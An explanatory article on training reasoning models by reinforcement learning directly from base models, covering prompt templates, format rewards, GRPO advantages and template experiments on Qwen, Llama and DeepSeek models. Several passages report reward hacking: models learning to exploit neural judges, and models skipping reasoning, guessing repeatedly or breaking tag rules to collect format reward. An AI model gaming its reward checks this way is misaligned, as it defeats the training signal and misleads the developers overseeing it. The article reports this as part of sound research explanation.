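# Prompt templates and format rewards in place of instruction tuning in reinforcement learning from base models

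## What instruction tuning does, and what a base model lacks without it

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It can produce text of any length by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers usually build one in stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, books and code. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has not been tuned to answer requests. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Last, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

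Since early 2025, some developers of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, have skipped the middle stage, instruction tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, made this approach known. Such a model still has to treat a question as something to answer, finish its reply, and put the answer where a checking program can find it. A *template*, a fixed piece of text around every question, helps with this, and often so does a reward for keeping to a prescribed format. How well the two can replace instruction tuning depends on what instruction tuning normally does.

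### A bare question and a base model

A base model given only the text "What is the sum of the first twenty odd numbers?" may write 400, as in a book of worked solutions, or it may write another question, such as "What is the sum of the first twenty even numbers?", as in an exercise sheet. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains that base models respond to questions with more questions because their training data may contain lists of questions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might continue a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe.

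The model may also answer and then fail to stop. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Meta's Llama 2, before fine-tuning, answered a question from the US bar exam, then invented a new one, wrote answer options for it and continued until it hit the token limit. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports a similar failure on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. A base model frequently produced the correct answer string and then continued into irrelevant text, most often starting with the marker that opens a new web document in its pretraining data. The paper connects the failure to the lack of explicit training in when to stop. The behaviour is ordinary for next-token prediction, since one document follows another in the pretraining data.

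The model may still be able to do the mathematics. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. So the model already links requests to responses after pretraining, but its output doesn't show this because some continuation that isn't a response is even more likely. It therefore makes sense to measure whether a model answers separately from how well it answers. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) does this with a score that compares the number of "answer-like" and "continuation-like" outputs and deliberately ignores their quality.

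"Base" refers to a stage of training, though, and does not fully determine how a model behaves. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers now commonly mix instruction data into pretraining. Some also gets in unintentionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Some base models therefore answer a bare question far more readily than others.

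### The five jobs of instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses. The training objective hardly changes from pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, on a much smaller and better set of texts, and usually only the tokens of the response count. With *k* pairs, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\text{response}_i \mid \text{request}_i),$$

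which means that it raises the probability of each example response given its request. Fixed markers show where the request ends and the response begins, and a further marker closes the response. From this one procedure a model picks up at least five separable habits:

1. It answers. Text between the request markers becomes something to respond to, even when it is a fragment such as "alligator and crocodile", which a base model would simply carry on.
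2. It stops. Every example response ends with the closing marker, so the model learns to produce that marker when the response is complete.
3. It puts the answer in a predictable place. If the examples end with the result inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame, new responses tend to end that way too.
4. It keeps to a manner of reply, which covers tone, language, layout and what to refuse. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero that did go through fine-tuning, DeepSeek had people rewrite reasoning into a conversational style, preferred the first person and kept each reply in one language.
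5. It obeys varied requests. The same model writes a poem, translates a letter or keeps to a word limit, depending on what the user asks for.

Some of these habits take very little training. Hewitt and colleagues compared several substitutes for instruction tuning with instruction tuning of the same model, using AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Against its instruction-tuned version, Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons with no further training, 43.3% after training on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted, and 23.7% after training only on solutions to school mathematics problems, although the test includes many other kinds of request. Training on chess games gave 2.1%, so extra training does not always help.

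They also tested the base model without any further training, using three hand-written rules to adjust its probabilities as it wrote. The rules raised the probability of ending the response a little with each token, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of fifteen particular tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, the model reached a win rate of 24.4%. Instruction data in Llama 2's pretraining may have contributed to these results, and nobody outside Meta can rule that out. However, OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include such data, rose from 4.7% to 43.7% with the response-only training. Base models seem to need only a small adjustment to do jobs 1 and 2, at least roughly, so a template could plausibly supply them. A win rate of 24% is still well below 50%, and a single preference score cannot show which of the five jobs accounts for the gap.

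### What zero-RL leaves out

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual order as pretraining, then SFT on instruction–response pairs, then reinforcement learning. In the older form of that last stage, a model of human preferences provides the score. For mathematics and code, a score is easier to get because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. A reward that a program gives for a correct final answer is called an *accuracy reward*.

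*Zero-RL* is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. DeepSeek tried it because it hypothesized that human-written reasoning might limit what a model explores, since the responses people write often leave out the checking and second thoughts that lead to a right answer. But dropping the example responses removes the teaching material for all five jobs, including those unrelated to reasoning. Training can then only strengthen or weaken what the model already produces.

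### How GRPO learns from a group of outputs

Most of the zero-RL experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek applied it to an instruction-tuned model, so most of the outputs it compared were recognisable answers. The same may not be true of a base model's outputs.

For each question, GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs from the current model and gives each a reward *r*. It then computes an *advantage* for each output, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

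$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much a single step can change their probabilities. GRPO compares each output with the others in its group, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

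With an accuracy reward alone, an output scores 1 if the checking program finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise. In a group of four outputs to the question about odd numbers, one might work through the sum and box the correct answer, 400. Another might box 380, a third might write five more exercises, and the last might reach 400 in the middle of a paragraph but never box it, so the program does not find it. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The boxed 400 gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. GRPO therefore discourages the stray exercises and the unboxed 400 as strongly as the arithmetic mistake, so an accuracy reward can teach a model to answer the question and box its answer without examples of either.

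| Correct outputs in a group of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct output | Advantage of an incorrect output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top row is the problem case for a base model. If all four outputs score 0, the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the group gives no reward-driven signal. Four correct outputs have the same effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation sets the strength of the update, so an even split between right and wrong outputs gives the strongest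 update. Some later experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. This changes the weighting, but silent groups still give no reward-driven signal because the numerator is also zero.

If a single output is correct with probability *p*, a group of *G* outputs is silent, meaning all correct or all wrong, with probability *pᴳ* + (1 − *p*)*ᴳ*. Suppose a base model produces a correct answer in a readable place only 2% of the time. About 92% of its groups of four are then silent. If a better template raised that rate to 30%, about 25% would be. The two rates are invented, but the arithmetic shows why the template can determine whether learning starts at all. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick report that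 44% of groups of eight are silent, including the all-correct groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every output fails and a model's relative performance. That fits the mechanism, but weaker models also fail more often, so the correlation alone cannot show that the missing signal held them back.

Before training, researchers often check whether a base model can begin to learn from reinforcement by measuring *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled outputs is correct. If each output has a 10% chance of being correct, eight samples contain at least one correct output about 57% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, use pass@8 for this check, reasoning that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct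 answer. After training, pass@k can also help show whether the model solves more problems or only solves the same ones more reliably. *DeepSeekMath* reports no rise in pass@k from GRPO on its instruction-tuned model, but Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found a clear rise when they started from base models.

### Three places where format enters

In the group of four, one output received no reward because it failed a requirement about form, although nobody had set a reward for form. Such requirements can enter training at three points, and published accounts do not always distinguish between them.

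The *template* is the fixed text around every question in the model's input. It may present the question as part of a conversation, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or say where to put the final answer. It changes which continuations are likely from the first token on, even before reinforcement learning begins. In their simplest prompt, Zeng and colleagues add only a label for the question, a label for the answer, and an invitation to think step by step at the start of the answer.

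A *format reward* depends only on whether the output has the required form. It acts through the advantage, after the model has generated the output. It can also provide a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If all four answers are wrong but one has the right form, that output gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update favours both its form and its wrong answer.

The *answer extractor* is the program that finds the final answer in the model's text for checking, and it determines what counts as an answer. The accuracy reward DeepSeek describes already includes a format requirement, since for mathematics problems the model has to give the final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a program can verify it. Liu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both train with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with nothing extra for tags or boxes,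 but their programs still have to identify which part of the output is the answer.

Such details can greatly affect a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a cybersecurity test, RedSage-Bench, whose released code cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its opening reasoning, before any answer, so the extractor received empty text and the score was 0.0%. With the cut-off removed, the same model scored 85.9% on the same questions with the same extractor. In GRPO training, a fault like that would have given every response in a group the same reward, leaving no signal to learn from. Scoring software can also be too lenient. The script in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* detected where Llama 2 began inventing a new question and deleted everything after that point, so a model that had not learned to stop was scored as if it had.

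An extractor therefore imposes a format even without a format reward, and some extractors are stricter than others. If the extractor reads only boxed answers, the unboxed 400 gets an advantage of −0.58. The same output might get full reward from an extractor that accepts the last number in the text, unless the model went on to another exercise and ended with a different number.

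## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a fixed template and a reward for tags

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used a template, a format reward and an answer extractor. DeepSeek described them in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), repeats the description almost word for word. Several later projects copied the template or changed only a sentence or two, so its exact wording matters beyond this one model.

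### The template, clause by clause

The R1 template consists of four sentences and two speaker labels. DeepSeek put the same text around every training question. For a base model, the template serves mainly as the opening of a document, which the model continues in the usual way for such documents.

The first sentence describes the text as "A conversation between User and Assistant". A question in a written conversation usually gets a reply, so the model is less likely to continue with a second exercise from the same sheet. In the next sentence, the user asks a question and "the Assistant solves it", which makes a solution more likely than, say, a question in return. At the end, the question follows "User:" and the prompt stops right after "Assistant:", so the model's next token is the first token of the reply. Together these parts take over job 1 of instruction tuning, answering. Instruction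 tuning uses special markers for the same purpose, but a model has to learn what they mean, whereas it has already seen many interviews and chat logs in pretraining.

The third sentence has the assistant think first, "in the mind", and then give the answer. This covers a small part of job 4, the manner of reply, because it sets the order but leaves tone, layout and language open. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one piece of reasoning.

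The fourth sentence handles job 3, putting the answer in a predictable place. It names a pair of think tags for the reasoning and a pair of answer tags for the answer, then gives an example with "reasoning process here" and "answer here" between the tags. The example may well matter more than the description, since language models are good at repeating patterns from earlier in a text. A model can also copy the example too literally. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with a very similar prompt, and some outputs contained phrases like "thinking process here" instead of any reasoning.

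No sentence in the template deals with job 2, stopping, so that job falls mostly to the reward. The closing answer tag is a natural place to end, but the model can always continue the transcript with another turn. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Ring-Zero*, where they trained base models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They compared two format rewards on the smaller model. The first required only think tags. Outputs grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers found endless garbled text after the answer. The second also required answer tags, with the model's end-of-text marker straight after the closing one, and this fixed the problem. Their training method gave extra weight to long outputs, which probably made the problem worse. DeepSeek's description of its own format reward mentions only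 the think tags, yet R1-Zero learned to finish its answers, so a looser rule doesn't prevent a model from learning to stop in every setup.

Job 5, obeying varied requests, has no clause either. Every request in R1-Zero's training was a problem to solve.

The template also doesn't mention the box that DeepSeek's accuracy reward may check for in mathematics, so a separate instruction is needed to request one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, an open project to reproduce R1-Zero's results. They added two sentences to the user's turn, one to repeat that the answer must go inside answer tags and one to warn that a program will take the final answer from the box.

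The template makes tagged outputs more likely but doesn't prevent untagged ones, so DeepSeek added a reward to further encourage the tags. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes the template as a system prompt that "constrains" R1-Zero's output to a specific format, which is a little strong for a base model.

### The reward and the training run

DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero is a sum of two parts with equal weight:

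$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

Programs compute both parts of the reward, accuracy and format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. For mathematics, the accuracy part is 1 or 0, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The format part rewards the model for putting its reasoning between think tags.

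In the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that the reward is "solely based on the correctness of final predictions", with no constraints on the reasoning itself. But the equation a few pages later includes a format term, and the *Nature* version contains the same mismatch. The introduction is perhaps best read as a claim about content, since neither part of the reward judges how the model reasons. It still misdescribes the training signal, and the omission matters most on questions that the model cannot yet answer.

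DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, for a total of 512, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The model therefore generated more than five million outputs, all from prompts containing the same four sentences. An output could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200 and twice that afterwards.

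DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that gives strong high-school students 30 problems a year, each with a numerical answer. Average pass@1, the chance that a single output is correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among several outputs, the score reached 86.7%.

The starting figure means that, before reinforcement learning, the model already gave a correct answer in a readable place about once in six attempts. If every question had been equally hard, about 93% of groups of 16 outputs would have included at least one correct answer. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share would have been lower, but GRPO clearly had some correct outputs to learn from.

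DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on the same test. If V3 nearly always puts its answer where the extractor can find it, and its tuning did not make it worse at mathematics, then format problems could explain at most about 24 of the 62 points that R1-Zero gained. This is a rough ceiling, and the real figure may be far lower, so most of the gain came from something other than learning where to write its answers.

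DeepSeek first tried the method on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and became repetitive as their outputs grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues reported steadily rising training rewards with a similar template on Qwen2.5 models as small as half a billion parameters.

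### Four outputs to one question

The effect of the format term is easiest to see in a small group. DeepSeek gives the two parts equal weight without putting a number on the format part, so the example assumes 1 point for each, which is also how Tang and colleagues score them. Take the question about the first twenty odd numbers again, with its answer of 400, and suppose that the extractor can read a boxed answer whether or not the output has tags. Four outputs come back:

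- 400, with tags: 1 + 1 = 2 points
- 400, without tags: 1 + 0 = 1 point
- 380, with tags: 0 + 1 = 1 point
- 380, without tags: 0 + 0 = 0 points

The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO makes the correct tagged output more likely and the wrong untagged one less likely. The correct answer without tags and the wrong answer with them both have an advantage of 0, so the reward doesn't push either one up or down in this group.

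Other projects chose different values. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1, to put correctness first. Xie and colleagues gave format more weight, with +1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. They then added +2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 for one that was missing or that the program could not read. Hu and colleagues used no format reward, but their program looked for the answer only between the answer tags. The table applies GRPO's formula to the same four outputs under each scheme. It compares only the rewards, since the last two projects used other reinforcement learning methods, and its third row assumes that an untagged answer counts as missing.

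| Reward scheme | Right, tagged | Right, untagged | Wrong, tagged | Wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1, format 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Accuracy 0.9, format 0.1 | +1.10 | +0.88 | −0.88 | −1.10 |
| Format ±1; answer +2, −1.5 or −2 | +1.58 | −0.86 | +0.15 | −0.86 |
| Accuracy 1, read only from answer tags | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The second column varies most. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights strongly reinforce a correct answer without tags, while the schemes in the last two rows discourage it. The scheme with no format reward discourages it more than DeepSeek's does, because the extractor can't find an answer without tags.

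Suppose the question is too hard and all four answers are wrong, but two of the outputs have tags. With an accuracy reward alone, every advantage would be zero, so the group would have no effect. With DeepSeek's sum, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the tags alone determine which outputs are favoured. Training also reinforces the wrong reasoning in the tagged outputs, but that reasoning varies from one output to the next while the tags stay the same, so over many such groups the model mainly learns to use the tags. The advantages are the same when every answer is right and half the outputs have tags.

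Lowering the weight of the format reward doesn't change this. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards in the all-wrong group are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, but their standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so after GRPO divides by it, the advantages are still +1 and −1. The smaller weight helps only in groups with some correct answers, where it makes format count for less than correctness. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages in the all-wrong group would be ±0.05 with a weight of 0.1 and ±0.5 with a weight of 1.

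### From likely to reliable

The format reward can only favour tagged outputs if the model produces some. The template makes them common enough for the reward to reinforce, and the reward then makes the model use the tags reliably. Given only a bare question, a base model would hardly ever wrap its working in these particular tags. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose it did so once in a thousand outputs. Only about 1.6% of groups of 16 would then contain a tagged output, and the format reward would be zero for every output in the other groups. If the template raised the rate to one in five, about 97% of groups would contain both tagged and untagged outputs, so the format reward could train the model on nearly every question.

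The format reward penalizes missing tags most heavily towards the end of this process, when almost every output has them. In a group of 16 wrong answers where 15 have tags and one does not, the 15 each get an advantage of about +0.26 and the exception gets −3.87. Once every output has tags, the format reward adds the same point to all of them and no longer affects the advantage. The updates are then the same as with an accuracy reward alone, unless an output omits the tags again.

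Hu and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a Qwen2.5 base model given their version of the template already produced well-formatted outputs with high probability. The share of such outputs then rose quickly in early training with only an accuracy reward. They concluded that a separate format reward was unnecessary and that the model might even exploit it. However, their template repeats the instruction to use answer tags, and their extractor ignores any text outside those tags, so the model still had to use them to earn any reward. Other base models follow such templates less readily, and Zeng and colleagues warn that a format reward can limit exploration in those models.

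Xie and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using the same template and rewards. The two had nearly identical curves for reward, output length and validation accuracy, and the instruction-tuned model scored slightly higher on the test. On this task, the template and rewards replaced almost everything that instruction tuning would have contributed. But the task was about as favourable as possible, because all the puzzles were of one kind, in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, and every answer had the same form.

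A model can also become more accurate without learning the template. In an online discussion at Open R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, one participant described training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small instruction-tuned model, with rewards for accuracy and format. When the size of the updates increased gradually at the start, the model learned both. When training began with full-sized updates, accuracy improved faster but the format reward stayed at zero. This could happen if updates for accuracy eliminated the few tagged outputs before the format reward could reinforce them, but a single informal run can't establish the cause.

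Partial credit makes it easier to get started. *SATQuest* (2025), which also trains on logic problems, uses a check adapted from Open R1 that gives a quarter of a point for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. An output with only an opening think tag then scores above one with no tags, so the model can learn about format from a group of outputs even when none is completely right. This check defines format more loosely, because it ignores tag order and would give the full point to four tags in a row with nothing between them. A second function in the same code measures how much of the output lies inside the correct pattern, which accounts for order and penalises text before or after the tags.

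Xie and colleagues had to close many such loopholes. Under their early rules, models skipped the thinking, put the reasoning inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, or went back to thinking after they had answered. The final version required each tag exactly once and in the right order, with genuine reasoning in the thinking section and a readable conclusion in the answer section. Rules about tags can easily grow to cover content in this way. Even under the final rules, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a strong tendency, left over from pretraining, to write blocks of Python code that broke the format, and penalties did not fully eliminate it.

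### Starting the reply inside the think tag

R1-Zero's template ends with "Assistant:", so the model has to write the opening think tag itself. Some reproductions instead end the prompt with the tag, which is called *prefilling*, and the model continues with its reasoning. Hu and colleagues do this, and Xie and colleagues recommend it because it makes the format much easier for a base model to follow.

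Suppose a base model writes the opening tag in 20% of its outputs and, once it has done so, completes the format 80% of the time. Without prefilling, 16% of its outputs have the full format. Prefilling the tag would raise this to about 80% before any training. It also prevents the model from avoiding the format in the most direct way, by answering at once, although the model can still close the tag immediately and leave the reasoning empty.

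However, prefilling the opening think tag can break the format check. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, lewtun asked why DeepSeek's distilled models never seemed to earn Open R1's format reward, when Qwen and Llama models did so almost immediately. DeepSeek's template for the distilled models put the opening think tag in the prompt. Open R1's check required that tag in the text the model wrote after the prompt, so even a correctly formatted output could hardly ever pass. These smaller models are not base models, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned them on outputs generated with R1's help, but the fault would affect a base model in the same way.

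The template's second quirk was that it removed everything before the closing think tag when formatting a finished reply, so the reasoning could be lost too. The check also expected answer tags, which these models do not normally write. One participant suggested restoring the missing think tag before the check, and the project eventually let users supply their own template.

A fault like this is easy to miss. If the format reward is zero for every output, it cancels out of GRPO's advantage, just as it does when every output earns it. Accuracy keeps improving, and the only symptom is a flat format-reward curve. The damage would be much greater in a scheme that checks the answer only if the format is correct, like the one Xie and colleagues use. Every output would then fail the format check, and the model would learn nothing about mathematics either.

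### Why DeepSeek constrained only the structure

DeepSeek says it deliberately kept the template plain. It limited its constraints to structure and avoided "content-specific biases" so that it could observe how the model developed on its own during training. The template therefore contains no advice to check a result, try another method or reason at length. The tags were also meant to mark off the reasoning clearly so that people could interpret and analyse it later.

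This makes sense as experimental design. The template stayed the same for all 10,400 steps, so it cannot by itself explain anything that changed during training. According to the supplement, DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's outputs and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. If the template had told the model to verify its work, nobody could have determined whether that increase came from training or from the model following the prompt.

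The design isn't perfectly neutral, though. The template's third sentence asks for thinking before the answer, so R1-Zero did not come up with that order unaided. The pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this exposed the base model to a significant amount of written reasoning. The training schedule had an influence too. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200 and credits that change with a jump in both accuracy and length, so part of the late surge in "wait" may have come from the longer limit.

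Later work at a larger scale kept the same division between structure and content. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a modified R1 template and a format reward of 1 or 0, even for open-ended tasks, where a trained model scores the answer from −5 to 5. Tang and colleagues needed a hand-designed reward to get orderly, self-checking reasoning from their 104-billion-parameter model. Their trillion-parameter model began to number its steps and check its work without one, and they argue that such aids become redundant with scale. They still kept the stricter format reward, with its tags and end-of-text marker, through every stage of reinforcement learning.

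## One question under three templates: tests on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a single template, so its results cannot show how much the wording mattered. Liu and colleagues tested six base models before any training, giving each model the same questions and changing only the text around them. They then trained one of the models under each template.

The tests used the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. Their version of the R1 template ends with the opening think tag. The Qwen-Math template uses the chat markers of Alibaba's Qwen models to separate a system message, the question and the start of the reply. The system message is an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in \boxed{}. With no template, the model receives only the question.

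### Which models answer

The first test measured only whether a model answers at all, which is job 1 of instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and gave them to six models: three Qwen2.5 models (the general 7B model and the 1.5B and 7B models specialised in mathematics), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. They instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark each output 1 if it attempted to answer the question and 0 if it was irrelevant or rambling, regardless of whether the answer was complete or correct.

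The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template, and the R1 template worked best for them. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of all the models, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The R1 template therefore helped the model for which DeepSeek wrote it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, so adding one could not raise their answering rate.

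The judge is a weak point. In a separate test for signs of self-reflection, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes misread long, complex outputs, and they added a keyword search as a second check. They describe no second check for the answering test. Still, a few misread outputs are unlikely to explain the gap between the lowest of the six rates and 100%.

Next they gave each model its best template and measured pass@8. All six models answered some of the questions correctly, so reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reward in each. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, above even the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base.

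With the R1 template, DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote phrases such as "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but on nearly half of the questions where they appeared, its outputs with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. Liu and colleagues also sorted both models' outputs to the 500 questions by type. Training turned most of the incorrect outputs into correct ones, but the number of unformatted outputs rose, so on these questions, at least, R1-Zero's improvement over its base model can't have come from better formatting.

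### What a template costs a Qwen model

An answering rate of 100% does not mean the answers are correct, so Liu and colleagues tested the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, the easier AMC contest, MATH-500 (500 test problems from MATH), Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Each model gave one output per question, always choosing its most likely next token, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The comparison included *4-shot prompting*, the traditional way to test a base model, which puts four worked examples before the question. The table gives the average score in percent.

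| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-shot prompting | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model had both the best and the worst score. On MATH-500, it solved 69.0% of the problems with no template and none with the R1 template. Even the Qwen-Math template, which uses Alibaba's own chat markers, lowered the small model's score by 9 points and the large one's by 12. Scores with no template were at least 60% higher than with 4-shot prompting, but the small model solved one more AIME problem with the Qwen-Math template than without it.

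The published results wrongly list the 7B model's AIME score without a template as 0.2. With one output for each of 30 problems, a single correct answer would give 3.3%, so a score of 0.2% is impossible. The printed average of 38.2 implies a score of about 20%, which was probably entered as a fraction instead of a percentage.

We can't tell from these scores why the R1 template lowered them so much, because an output scores zero if the reasoning is wrong, if the scoring program can't find the answer, or if the model runs out of tokens before answering. In their logic-puzzle experiments, Xie and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B break a similar format by writing Python code, so misplaced answers may account for some of the zeros.

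### The joined-text hypothesis

Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question–answer pairs from chat models. They hypothesize that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the result as ordinary text. For a question *q* and an answer *o*, that training raises

$$\log p(q, o) = \log p(q) + \log p(o \mid q).$$

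Instruction tuning raises the last term. Raising the first term only teaches the model to predict questions. A model trained this way would learn to follow a question with its answer, without any markers between them. The bare question would then be its most familiar prompt, and a template would put the question in a context where the model had rarely seen an answer follow.

This would explain both the perfect answering rate and the drop in scores under a template. It would also mean that these base models had already gone through something close to supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Alibaba has not released the data.

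### Twelve training runs

Training might repair the damage a template does to a model's first outputs. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Dr. GRPO under each of the three templates, on each of four question sets. The largest, ORZ, has 57,000 varied problems, including AIME questions. The others are MATH, with 12,000 problems; GSM8K, with 8,000 grade-school problems; and ASDiv, with 2,000 basic arithmetic and algebra problems. All the runs used only an accuracy reward.

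The runs started with very different average benchmark scores, but training with any of the templates could bring the score to about 40%, given a suitable set of questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly fitting template destroys ability the model already has, and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

How well a question set worked for training depended on the template. Under the R1 template, runs on narrow question sets levelled off at lower scores than runs on broader ones. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K gave the best final score and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on the benchmarks, although GSM8K's questions are much easier than the benchmark questions.

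Liu and colleagues explain this by what training has to accomplish under each template. Under a template that fits reasonably well, the model already tends to produce sound solutions to hard problems, and training only has to make it do so more reliably. Grade-school questions are enough for that, because the habit of working through a problem and stating the result is much the same for easy and hard problems. Under the R1 template, those solutions are rare, and training has to make them likely again. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the sampled outputs. Basic arithmetic exercises seldom elicit a counting argument or a trigonometric identity, so such methods presumably stay rare under the R1 template unless the training questions call for them.

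All twelve runs used the same small model, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The GSM8K result in particular may depend on how much mathematics the model had already learned.

### How a low start inflates the gain

If several runs end at about the same score, the one that started lowest improves the most. The table assumes that each run ends at 40%.

| Template | Average score before training | Apparent gain |
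|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 32 points |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 16 points |
| No template | 33.1 | 7 points |

A paper that reported only the first row could claim that reinforcement learning had multiplied the model's score by five, even though the trained model would be no better than the one in the last row.

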